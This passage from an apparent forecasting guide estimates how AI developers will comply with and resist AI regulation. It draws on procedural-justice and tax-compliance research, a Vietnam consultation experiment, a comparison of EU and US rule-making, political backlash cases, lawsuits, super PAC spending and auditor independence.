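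If companies behave the same way, how a government wrote an AI rule helps predict how well they will follow it. This would matter most for duties that inspectors can hardly check, such as testing a model thoroughly, because a sense of obligation still motivates compliance when nobody is watching.

### Fair treatment and obedience

Researchers usually divide procedural justice into four parts, which the review *Procedural justice and police legitimacy* lists for encounters with the police. Each has a counterpart in AI regulation:

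- **Participation:** the developer can give its side before officials decide.
- **Neutrality:** officials apply the same standard to its rivals.
- **Respect:** officials treat its staff politely and take their rights seriously.
- **Trustworthy motives:** officials show, usually by explaining their reasons, that they are trying to prevent harm and not to punish a critic or help a friend.

In 64 studies from 1990 to early 2018, people who thought the authorities treated them fairly were more likely to see those authorities as legitimate and to obey the law. The correlation between fair treatment and legitimacy is moderate. Results varied widely between studies, and there were modest signs of publication bias.

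Most of this evidence can't show that fair treatment causes obedience. Someone who often breaks the law has more unpleasant encounters with the police and may therefore rate officers as unfair. Someone brought up to respect authority may rate the police highly and obey the law regardless of how officers behave.

Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made this objection in 2017, arguing that it was premature to reform policing on these principles without better causal studies, according to *Recent publications on procedural fairness* (2017). Tyler replied that experiments and other causal studies from different fields were enough to act on. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) reviewed the newer evidence and reached a conclusion similar to their first. *The limits of procedural justice* also reports little evidence for the common claim that fair procedure matters more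 to people than a fair outcome.

Nagin and Telep argue more convincingly than Tyler about policing and crime. But Tyler's reply is still useful to a forecaster because it leads towards experiments in which an authority changed its procedure and researchers then measured what people did. Tax authorities and one business association have run experiments close to this.

### Trust and power in taxation

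The psychologists Erich Kirchler, Erik Hoelzl and Ingrid Wahl proposed the "slippery slope" model of tax compliance in 2008. In this model, compliance depends on how far taxpayers trust the authority and how much power they think it has to catch and punish evaders. A graph of compliance against both slopes down towards the corner where trust and power are low.

Trust in an authority and fear of its power can produce the same compliance rate. Taxpayers who trust the authority comply voluntarily, while those who only fear it comply because they have to and will look for ways to avoid paying. Power can also damage trust, for instance when honest taxpayers feel that auditors treat them as suspects.

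Larissa Batrancea and colleagues tested the model in 2019 with about 14,500 people in 44 countries. They asked participants to imagine living in a country whose tax authority was trusted or distrusted, and powerful or weak. Both trust and power raised the intention to pay, though power added less where trust was already high. Voluntary compliance was highest when the authority was trusted, and enforced compliance was highest when it was powerful. The results were impressively consistent across countries, but they measure intentions about an imaginary country, and the vaccine mandates showed that intentions can differ greatly from behaviour.

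For an AI rule, the model suggests asking what would happen if the regulator lost some of its power. Suppose a developer has a 95 per cent chance of submitting its next model for government tests while officials can threaten it with export controls, and there is a 20 per cent chance that a court removes the threat first. Without the threat, the developer would submit with a probability of 80 per cent if it trusted the scheme and 50 per cent if it did not. Its overall chance of submitting is

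0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 92 per cent with trust, and

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 86 per cent without it.

The whole six-point difference comes from the scenario in which the threat disappears. While the threat lasts, the two schemes would have identical records, so a good record under strong pressure is weak evidence of trust.

### Moral appeals to taxpayers

A government might hope to raise compliance cheaply by telling people why they ought to obey. Tax authorities have tested this in many randomised trials, using letters that explain what taxes pay for, point out that most people pay on time, or appeal to fairness or duty.

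*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) combined 270 estimates from 53 papers. About 25 per cent of taxpayers who received no letter complied. This figure is low because more than half the estimates came from people who were already late. A neutral reminder raised compliance by 2.7 percentage points. Moral appeals and similar messages raised it by a further 1.4 points, and warnings about audits or fines by a further 3.2.

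Of 1,000 such taxpayers, about 250 would pay without a letter, 277 after a reminder, 291 after a reminder with a moral appeal and 309 after a reminder with a warning. More of the non-compliance that letters can fix comes from forgetfulness than from a lack of moral feeling.

Even the estimate of 14 extra payers is uncertain. Antinyan and Asatryan (2020), an earlier version of the same analysis with 45 trials, found moral appeals ineffective on average. The later version found signs that researchers had reported results selectively, which would make the letters look more effective than they are. The effects were strongest in the very short run.

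Raising compliance by 1.4 percentage points among ten million taxpayers would be worthwhile, since a letter costs little. Among five frontier developers, the same increase would mean an expected 0.07 more companies complying. A minister's speech about responsibility should therefore not change the forecast for those companies.

These trials are a weak test of Tyler's theory, though, because a letter about schools and hospitals does not give the taxpayer a hearing or make the tax authority any fairer. The better test is to change how the authority treats people, and researchers have tried that with companies.

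### A consultation experiment in Vietnam

The best evidence on firms comes from Malesky and Taussig's *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*. They worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association with close ties to the government, while the labour ministry was drafting a rule to protect workers who handle dangerous chemicals. Of 2,635 eligible firms around Hanoi, 1,200 agreed to take part.

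Between October 2014 and January 2015, teams visited every firm and met the chief executive or the most senior manager on site. Malesky and Taussig had assigned the firms at random to three groups:

| Group | Firms | What happened at the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 388 | Saw a video about the chamber's work on draft regulations in general |
| Informed | 295 | Received the draft rule and saw a video on its 11 most demanding clauses |
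| Consulted | 517 | Received the same information, then answered questions about the cost and quality of each clause and how to improve it |

The informed group makes this a much better experiment because comparing it with the consulted group separates two effects of consultation. Being consulted may change a firm's view of the government, but it also tells the firm early what a rule will require, which could improve compliance on its own.

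About 13 months after the first visit, the chamber sent chemical safety experts to offer free advice and judge how fully each factory complied. By then 830 firms remained in the study, all facing the same final rule.

The share of consulted firms agreeing that officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them rose from 49.8 to 73.4 per cent. Among the other firms it rose from 52.4 to 69.2 per cent, perhaps because the visits had impressed them too. The gain from consultation is the difference between the two increases, 6.8 percentage points. This estimate comes from one survey question, which is more about regulators' competence than their right to rule.

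The firms' behaviour is more informative. After meeting the expert, 38 per cent of the 830 firms refused to let the expert see the factory. Malesky and Taussig estimate that consulted firms were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to agree. Firms that had only received information were no more willing than the control group.

The effect of consultation on safety is less certain. Malesky and Taussig counted firms that refused the inspection as meeting none of the relevant clauses. By this measure, firms in the consulted group met an average of 40 per cent of the clauses, compared with 35 per cent in the informed group and 36 per cent in the control group. After adjusting for firm size, industry and location, they estimated that consultation raised compliance by 5.5 percentage points.

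Most of this gain seems to come from opened doors and not from safer factories. The unadjusted estimates imply that about 66 per cent of consulted firms and 60 per cent of control firms let the expert in. Average compliance among the factories that the experts actually saw was therefore about

40 / 66 = 61 per cent in the consulted group, and

36 / 60 = 60 per cent in the control group.

This could hide a real improvement if consultation persuaded some of the less safe firms to allow an inspection. Malesky and Taussig also compared similar firms that had all allowed one. Consulted firms did about five points better, but this comparison left only 162 firms and the result could be due to chance. The estimated effect of consultation ranges from a gain of about eight points under the most favourable assumptions about the firms that refused to a loss of about six under the least favourable.

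There are other reasons for caution. The plan Malesky and Taussig wrote before the experiment did not list factory access as a measure of compliance, and the compliance scores depended on the experts' judgement. Fewer than half of eligible firms joined, and those that did may have been friendlier to the government than the rest.

Consultation seems to have worked mainly because managers cared that someone had asked them. Only 28 per cent of consulted firms made comments specific enough to be useful, and firms' comments led directly to only three changes in the text. The estimated effects were larger when Malesky and Taussig left out the firms that had made useful comments, along with similar firms in the other groups.

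The effect in Vietnam was strongest among small and medium-sized firms, which rarely had any say in the rules. The experiment is therefore a better guide to smaller AI developers, and to businesses that build products on other companies' models, than to frontier developers. A company whose chief executive already meets ministers will hardly change its view of the government because of one more invitation. For the first two groups, a genuine consultation might justify adding about four percentage points to the starting estimate that a firm will post a required document, but for a frontier developer one or two points would be enough.

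The finding on access may apply better to AI, because AI regulators also depend on companies' willingness to show inspectors more than the rules require. A forecaster should expect a fair process to help most with requests that companies can refuse, such as an evaluator asking to talk to the engineers who ran a test.

### How Brussels and Washington wrote their rules

The European Union drew up its Code of Practice largely in public. Independent experts chaired the drafting groups, which had about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. The chairs published three drafts before the final version of July 2025, so companies could see clauses and object to them before they became final.

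The United States handled its pre-release testing framework very differently. President Trump's June 2026 order invited developers to give the government access to certain advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework by 1 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that the order requires tests of models' hacking ability to be classified.

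On 4 August the White House went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations. Both accounts can be true if officials included only a few small companies. More than 25 groups from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the text.

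The seven-page framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then the non-profit group Protect Democracy had sued for the text, the names of the companies involved and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, on grounds including national security, companies' confidential information and legal advice (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*).

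Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and detailed results might help attackers. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish which models the tests cover, what they assess, how long a review takes and what happens when a model does badly.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials treat rivals alike. The framework exempts open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). There may be a good reason for this, but a company that must wait for review while an open rival launches immediately will want to know what it is.

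Anthropic has particular reason to be suspicious. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". In June the Commerce Department's export controls forced it to withdraw two models. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that later that month OpenAI also faced restrictions and had to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, with officials approving access case by case. The companies' models may have posed different risks, but without a public standard neither company can check whether officials judged them the same way.

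### A scoring sheet

A forecaster can answer each of four questions about a rule with a score of zero (no), one (partly) or two (yes). The scores below are judgements based on what an outsider can see.

| Question | EU Code of Practice | US testing framework |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials consult a wide range of those affected? | 2: developers large and small, academics and civil society | 1: selected companies |
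| Are the reasons and tests public? | 1: the text is public, but developers choose many of their own tests | 0: neither is public |
| Do officials treat rivals alike? | 2: the same threshold applies wherever a developer is based | 0: open models are exempt, and nobody outside can check the rest |
| Can a company appeal? | 2: EU courts can cancel or reduce a fine under the AI Act | 0: the government has announced no route |
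| Total | 7 | 1 |

The score should reflect the view of whoever has to comply. A company that has read the seven pages might give the American framework a three or four, since it knows the procedure and may have been able to comment on it. A small developer that the White House never invited would probably agree with the score of one.

In theory a company doesn't need a way to appeal against a voluntary scheme because it can decline to take part. 高 reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubts this, because she thinks companies have no room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

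Companies may comply in the short run even when a rule scores low on legitimacy. Forlini reports that OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model. In the slippery slope model's terms, this looks more like enforced than voluntary compliance, though both companies may also have wanted the government's help in finding flaws. A high score doesn't guarantee agreement either, since Meta declined to sign the European code even though it could take part in drafting it.

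The adjustment to the forecast should therefore be small. For a continuing duty that is hard to check, it seems reasonable to add one percentage point for each point above a score of four and subtract one for each point below. If the same large developer faced a binding duty under each approach, the starting range of 65 to 85 per cent for keeping a specific commitment would become 68 to 88 per cent with the European score and 62 to 82 per cent with the American one. Registration and other simple duties need no adjustment. A forecaster who has already lowered the estimate because officials gave orders without reasons should not lower it again for that reason.

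Secrecy affects the measurement of compliance more than the estimate of it. Nobody outside the process knows which models the framework covers or what developers have to do, so outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate. A public question about the framework has to be about something outsiders can see, such as whether the White House will publish it by 30 June 2027.

### Consultation and capture

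The main argument against consulting companies about a rule is that they will use the opportunity to weaken it. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Malesky and Taussig cite research on US rule-making which found that commenters can get rules changed in their own interest, and that businesses succeed at this more often than other commenters.

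Regulatory capture can raise the compliance rate while making the rule less useful. Suppose a draft rule requires ten weeks of safety testing, and 70 per cent of developers would comply while the rest would do none. After a consultation, officials cut the requirement to four weeks, and 95 per cent comply. Average testing falls from 7 weeks (0.70 × 10) to 3.8 weeks (0.95 × 4). A forecaster should therefore record the rule's requirements before and after the consultation, as well as the compliance rate.

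Regulatory capture probably doesn't explain the results in Vietnam, because every firm faced the same final text and a weaker rule would have helped all three groups. But that consultation reached hundreds of ordinary firms with little influence. The risk of capture is much greater with roughly five frontier developers, each with its own lobbyists. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that the drafting of the European code gave the big model providers privileged access, including their own workshops.

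Even if the government refuses to consult, these companies can always ask officials for a private meeting, so the practical choice is usually whether others can see their influence. Large companies could discuss the American framework with officials, while most of their smaller rivals and critics could not. That gives the large companies a chance to shape the rules but does little to make anyone else trust the government.

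In Vietnam, inviting firms to comment improved their opinion of their regulators even though few comments changed anything. A government could therefore in principle win goodwill with a sham consultation, asking questions and ignoring the answers. *The limits of procedural justice* argues that methods of gaining compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as proof that they work.

Comparing successive drafts helps to detect both problems. If the text hardly changes despite serious objections, the consultation may have been for show. If most changes reduce what developers must do, and developers asked for them, it is reasonable to suspect capture, though some of those changes may correct mistakes that only the companies could have spotted. Anyone can compare drafts of the European code, but outsiders have neither an earlier draft nor the final text of the American framework.

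## Forecasting political and legal opposition

A company that fails to change a rule while officials are writing it can still ask a governor to veto it, a court to suspend it or Congress to override it. If one of them does, the number of companies that would have obeyed no longer matters much. Forecasters should therefore make separate estimates of whether a rule will survive in its present form and who will comply with it.

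### How backlash forms

Patashnik (2023) argues in *Countermobilization* that policies provoke backlash by imposing losses, going too far or threatening arrangements people already rely on. But many policies impose losses and meet little resistance. Opponents are more likely to fight when the costs fall heavily on a few of them, when they are already organised, when a visible event gives them a reason to act, and when they have allies in power.

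Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year. If five companies split the cost equally, each loses $200 million and can sensibly spend several million on lobbyists and lawyers to oppose it. If 100 million customers split it equally, each loses $10 and few will write a letter to oppose it.

Widely shared burdens can still cause a backlash if people notice them every day. In the 1970s US regulators required that new cars not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers lost only a few seconds a trip, but they found the rule so irritating that Congress ended it after little more than a year.

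AI safety rules have so far met opposition mainly from industry. Compliance costs fall on a few developers with lobbyists and trade associations, while few people would notice whether a company had published a safety framework. A deployment ban could also provoke public opposition, because millions of people might lose a service they use daily. Forecasters should estimate industry and public opposition separately, since companies can sue and lobby within weeks, whereas voters usually have to wait for an election.

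### Votes lost in Milan and Ontario

Milan announced in July 2018 that it would ban the most polluting cars from most of the city. *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,073 of the city's car owners to see whether the ban had changed their votes. Owners of banned cars reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17 per cent of a typical resident's annual income.

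The ban covered diesel cars in the emissions class Euro 4, but not petrol cars in that class or any cars in the cleaner class Euro 5. Colantone and colleagues used this to calculate

effect = (diesel Euro 4 − petrol Euro 4) − (diesel Euro 5 − petrol Euro 5),

where each term is the share of owners who voted for Lega, the populist right-wing party that campaigned against the ban. The first bracket includes the effect of the ban and any general difference between diesel and petrol drivers. Subtracting the second bracket removes the general difference.

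Owning a banned car raised the chance of voting for Lega in the May 2019 European election by an average of 13.5 percentage points across six estimates, which ranged from 9 to 18 points. Lega's support in the whole sample was 24.4 per cent. The largest estimate has an uncertainty range of about 3 to 34 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Respondents were also recalling their votes 20 months after the election.

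The ban did not apply to Euro 4 diesels until October 2019, five months after the election, so their owners were reacting to a loss they knew was coming. A government that schedules a rule to start just after an election may therefore still face a backlash in that election.

Affected owners did not become more hostile to environmental policy, and Colantone and colleagues found no significant loss of votes for the mayor's party. Most of the new Lega voters had previously supported small parties. The owners seem to have objected to paying for a policy that benefited everyone.

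The city offered some owners money towards a new vehicle or public transport. Owners who received compensation were no more likely to vote for Lega than people whose cars were not banned. This is consistent with compensation preventing backlash but doesn't prove it, because owners had to apply, and those who did may have differed from the rest. Some also received the money after the election, so their votes could only have been influenced by the hope of getting it.

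The ban covered about 17 per cent of the vehicles registered in Milan. If every affected owner had reacted like the Euro 4 diesel owners, Lega's share among all car owners would have risen by 0.17 × 13.5, or about 2.3 points. The ban may also have won the mayor votes from people who wanted cleaner air, but the study did not measure this effect.

Losses confined to one place can have more political effect. In 2009 the Canadian province of Ontario passed a law that let companies build wind turbines without local planning approval. A 2010 poll found that 90 per cent of residents supported wind energy in their region. Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, compared voting districts that had an existing or proposed turbine with similar districts that had none. Companies had chosen sites mainly for their wind, so differences between the districts are unlikely to reflect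 where the government was already unpopular.

The governing Liberal Party's vote fell by 4 to 10 per cent in the districts with turbines, and the effect extended about three kilometres from the turbines. Stokes estimates that the party lost about 6,050 votes in total in the 2011 election. The Liberals fell one seat short of a majority and then effectively stopped approving new turbines. It isn't certain that the lost votes denied them the majority, but more than 50 local groups had campaigned against the turbines, and the government responded to those groups rather than to the 90 per cent.

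### Stockholm's congestion charge

Public opposition to a rule can fade after the rule takes effect. Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the city centre in January 2006, as a trial. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) analysed six surveys conducted between 2004 and 2011. Support fell after politicians decided on the trial, and two-thirds of people were against the charge before it began. By 2011 more than two-thirds were in favour.

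Traffic into the centre had fallen by about 22 per cent, and queues were much shorter. In a referendum that September, 53 per cent voted to keep the charge. Opponents had proposed the referendum because they were confident of winning, but the city held it after the trial. If residents had voted before the trial, in 2005, they would probably have rejected the charge.

The result also depended on whose votes counted. Several surrounding municipalities held their own referendums, which had no legal force, and a count of all the votes would have shown a majority against the charge. However, only municipalities where the charge was unpopular had chosen to hold these extra referendums.

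Eliasson found that people's beliefs about the congestion charge's effects changed little, and that support rose even among those whose beliefs had not changed. Seeing shorter queues therefore cannot fully explain the rise in support. People did not notice more than half of the change in their own attitudes. They may have got used to paying and stopped thinking of the charge as a political issue.

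This matters for AI rules because their benefits are hard to see. Drivers can notice emptier roads, but nobody notices a cyberattack that a safety test prevented. An AI rule could still become more popular after it starts if familiarity was the main cause in Stockholm, but probably not if visible benefits were.

Support does not always keep growing. Gothenburg introduced a congestion charge similar to Stockholm's in 2013, and *The Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support there was declining while Stockholm's was still increasing. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support fell slightly after the cities revised their systems. A regulator that tightens an accepted rule may therefore have to regain public support.

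### Vetoes, lawsuits and delays

The table lists the best-known fights over AI rules up to December 2026. Some of these rules concern discrimination or training data, but opponents could use the same methods against a safety rule.

| Rule | What opponents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Lobbied the legislature and governor | Governor vetoed it in 2024; the milder SB 53 followed |
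| US compute reporting under Executive Order 14110 | Supported a new president who opposed it | President revoked the order in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Lobbied against it | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 2013, on disclosing training data | xAI sued | Trial court refused to suspend it; xAI appealed |
| Colorado AI Act, on discrimination by AI | Lobbied; xAI and the US government sued | Legislature postponed it, then rewrote it |
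| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as hiring tools | Asked for more time | EU postponed the duties by more than a year |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Asked for more time | Enforceable on schedule in August 2026 |

Opponents stopped or removed two of the seven rules and delayed two more. The other three went ahead on time. These are famous cases, so opponents probably succeed less often in general. The EU had practical reasons for its delay, including unfinished technical standards, so lobbying was not the only cause.

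How a rule is made affects how easily opponents can remove it. A president can revoke an executive order in a day. Repealing a statute takes a majority in the legislature, and legislators who voted for it may not want to admit a mistake. A change of government therefore threatens a rule made by order more than one made by statute.

The Colorado case shows how a company can gain from a lawsuit without winning it. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, less than three months before Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect, arguing that the law forced it to express certain views, burdened trade between states, was too vague and denied people equal treatment. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case two weeks later, making only the equal treatment argument. Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to suspend it (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026,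 *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

The agreement gave xAI most of the benefit of an injunction, a court order that stops the state from enforcing a law, although no judge had ruled. A forecaster who counts only injunctions would miss such agreements.

Colorado's legislature later rewrote the law, but the lawsuit may not have been the main reason. The governor and attorney general had already expressed doubts about the law, and legislators had been trying to amend it.

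Developers could use some of xAI's arguments against safety laws, such as that a duty to publish a safety framework compels speech, or that California is regulating companies in other states. The Justice Department's argument would not apply, because it concerns how Colorado's law treats race and sex. California's training-data law, which the trial court refused to suspend, is a closer comparison with SB 53 because both require disclosure. One ruling is weak evidence, and the appeal was still undecided in April.

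The federal government has also tried to stop state AI laws in general. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The Commerce Department was supposed to list the most burdensome laws by 11 March 2026, but Cooper and colleagues noted in late April that it had not published a list.

Congress could do more than the task force by passing a federal law that overrides state laws, which is known as pre-emption. The news site NOTUS reports that two attempts to limit state AI laws failed in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them. One was a moratorium that the Senate removed from a budget bill. In June 2026 Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a narrower, three-year version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan had dropped the idea by November.

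Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. Industry would welcome a standard that replaced state laws but might fight one that added to them, so a forecast of "federal AI legislation" needs to specify which kind it covers.

A developer's political allies can also change sides. The administration attacked Colorado's law in April, but by the autumn it was pressing frontier developers to hire safety auditors. A developer that expects the administration's help against a safety rule may not get it.

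### What the super PACs bought

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. This split is unusual for a regulated industry, and it weakens opposition to safety rules because legislators hear from frontier developers on both sides.

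AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two super PAC networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, 42 per cent of their spending on all primaries. Fortune (2026) put the total at $27 million, probably because it counted more groups.

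Leading the Future spent about $8 million to keep Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, out of Congress. He lost, but Micah Lasher, who won the seat, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

It did worse in November. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans supported by either network lost. But Democrats won control of Congress, so many of these candidates might have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

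Election results are a poor measure of political influence because they can overstate or understate it. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A group that supports candidates in safe seats will have many winners even if its money has no effect. Counting winners would also miss any legislator who quietly dropped a bill after seeing the attacks on Bores.

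Stan reports that Leading the Future started the campaign with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. It can still threaten a few candidates, but legislators have less reason to fear it than they did a year earlier. I would therefore slightly lower the estimated chance of dilution, but only in the United States.

### How firm is public support?

Companies opposing AI rules have little public sympathy. A CNN poll in September 2026 found that over 75 per cent of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). In Ohio, 71 per cent favoured a temporary ban on building data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

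Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and all but one went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the measures, including outright bans in several towns and bans elsewhere on sites using more than 25 megawatts. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres also helped shape important congressional races.

These votes are weak evidence of support for AI safety laws. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces them to utility bills and pollution. People living near a proposed data centre would bear a local burden, much like Ontarians near a turbine, and may care little whether a developer in California tests its models. The measures also reached the ballot in places where opponents were already organised, so the results don't represent the whole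 country.

A poll about fears says even less about a specific rule. Someone can worry about AI and still think a licensing law would make things worse. The forecaster should read the full question and check whether it names the duty, who would bear the cost and what people would lose. Two versions of the same question would be more useful than either alone:

- Should the government have to approve powerful AI models before companies release them?
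- Should it have to approve them if this raised the price of AI services by $5 a month and delayed new models by three months?

If support fell from 75 to 55 per cent between the two versions of the question, the lower figure would be the better guide to opinion once the rule was in force. The pollster should ask different people each version, because respondents who see both may try to be consistent. Where no poll makes this comparison, the results from Milan and Ontario can help set a range.

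Suppose a country has a million voters, and 700,000 of them support a deployment ban. The ban takes away a service that 100,000 others value. If they reacted as strongly as Milan's car owners, 13,500 of them would move to a party that opposed the ban. To make up the loss, the government would need to win over 13,500 of the ban's 700,000 supporters, or about 1.9 per cent. That may be difficult, since few people change their vote to reward a government for a rule that takes nothing away from them.

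The comparison with Milan probably exaggerates the danger, because losing a chatbot that has good legal substitutes is much less serious than losing €3,750. If the reaction were a tenth as strong, only 1,350 people would change their votes, and the government could offset that loss by gaining 0.2 per cent of its supporters. The higher estimate better suits people who have built a business on the banned model or who use an AI companion they cannot replace.

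Price rises should usually provoke less opposition than withdrawals, because they spread the cost. But a large, sudden increase that customers could easily blame on the rule might provoke opposition more like that in the seat belt case.

### From opponents to probabilities

The forecaster can prepare the estimate in four steps:

1. **List the losers.** Estimate what the rule would cost each group, and whether a few members would bear most of it.
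2. **List their means.** A developer may have lawyers and campaign money, while users mostly have votes and a few may organise protests.
3. **List the venues.** Opponents may try the legislature, the governor, state or federal courts, Congress or a referendum. Check who is in charge of each and what they have said about the rule.
4. **Mark the dates.** These include the deadline for a veto, the start date, court hearings and elections.

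Opponents tend to sue shortly before a rule takes effect. xAI challenged California's training-data law in December 2025, just before it took effect, and Colorado's law in the spring before its planned start. The absence of lawsuits a year ahead is therefore weak evidence that none will come.

An injunction requires several things to happen, so it helps to estimate each one. If there is a 40 per cent chance that someone sues, a 30 per cent chance that the court then suspends a main duty, and an 80 per cent chance that the suspension survives an appeal, the probability is

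0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = about 10 per cent.

The ranges below are judgements for a US state law in the two years after the governor signs it. No state has yet passed a licensing law for frontier models, so the ranges in the third column are based on the higher cost of such a law to developers.

| Outcome | Law requiring disclosure and reports | Law requiring licences or allowing bans |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of at least three months | 15–35% | 30–50% |
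| Dilution of a main duty | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Injunction against a main duty | 5–15% | 15–35% |
| Repeal or federal pre-emption | 5–15% | 10–25% |

These outcomes can overlap, as delay and rewriting did in Colorado. Taking the middle of each range for a disclosure law gives 25, 30, 10 and 10 per cent. If the four were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (0.75 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.90) = 57 per cent.

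The chance could be as low as 30 per cent if the same laws tended to suffer all of them. About 45 per cent would be reasonable where opponents are well funded but divided.

Dilution after a law has passed can raise the compliance rate, just as regulatory capture can while officials are writing it. Suppose a law requires ten developers to have an independent safety audit every year from January 2027, and 80 per cent would comply. By the end of 2028 it would produce

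10 × 2 × 0.80 = 16 audits.

After lobbying, the legislature limits the duty to the five largest developers and postpones it for a year. All five comply, which gives 5 × 1 × 1.00 = 5 audits. The compliance rate has risen from 80 to 100 per cent, but the number of audits has fallen by more than two-thirds. The opponents have largely succeeded without any company breaking the law.

With a 30 per cent chance of that dilution, the forecast is 0.70 × 16 + 0.30 × 5, or 12.7 audits. The expected compliance rate is 86 per cent, higher than if the law were certain to stay intact. A forecaster who reported only that rate would make the opponents' chance of success look like an improvement, even though it lowers the expected number of audits from 16 to 12.7.

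## Choosing design features that reduce evasion and backlash

Governments often calm opponents by reducing what a rule requires. They can sometimes keep the same requirements and increase compliance by changing who checks for compliance, what happens after a breach, or when the rule takes effect. Some of these changes reduce evasion but provoke more opposition, so a forecaster has to estimate both effects.

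### Who picks and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant normally chooses and pays. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system at randomly chosen plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

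Under the normal system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The new system produced far fewer false passes, and the plants cut their pollution. In the experiment described earlier, the same regulator achieved little by adding inspections, so better information seems to have helped more than extra visits.

The reforms were introduced together, so we can't tell how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to measure than AI risk. Two competent teams can test the same model and disagree, so a dishonest AI audit is harder to expose.

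An invented example shows why the choice of auditor matters. An auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and finds a serious fault. If the auditor reports the fault, it has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped by the developer and losing three years of fees, or $6 million. If it hides the fault, it has a 5 per cent chance of being found out and losing $20 million in other business.

Expected cost of honesty: 0.50 × $6 million = $3 million

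Expected cost of hiding the fault: 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million

If a public body assigned and paid the auditor, honesty would cost it nothing and hiding the fault would still cost $1 million.

### California's auditors and the evaluators inside the labs

California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" to assess AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer may pay such an organisation at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a clean report but not the $3 million loss in the example, because the developer can still choose another organisation next year. The law also doesn't require developers to have an audit, so those with the most to hide can avoid one.

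A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law. The state can remove an auditor for misconduct, and anyone can report it. Earlier versions would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final version, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bans job talks only during the audit, so an auditor could give a developer a favourable report and apply for a job there the next day.

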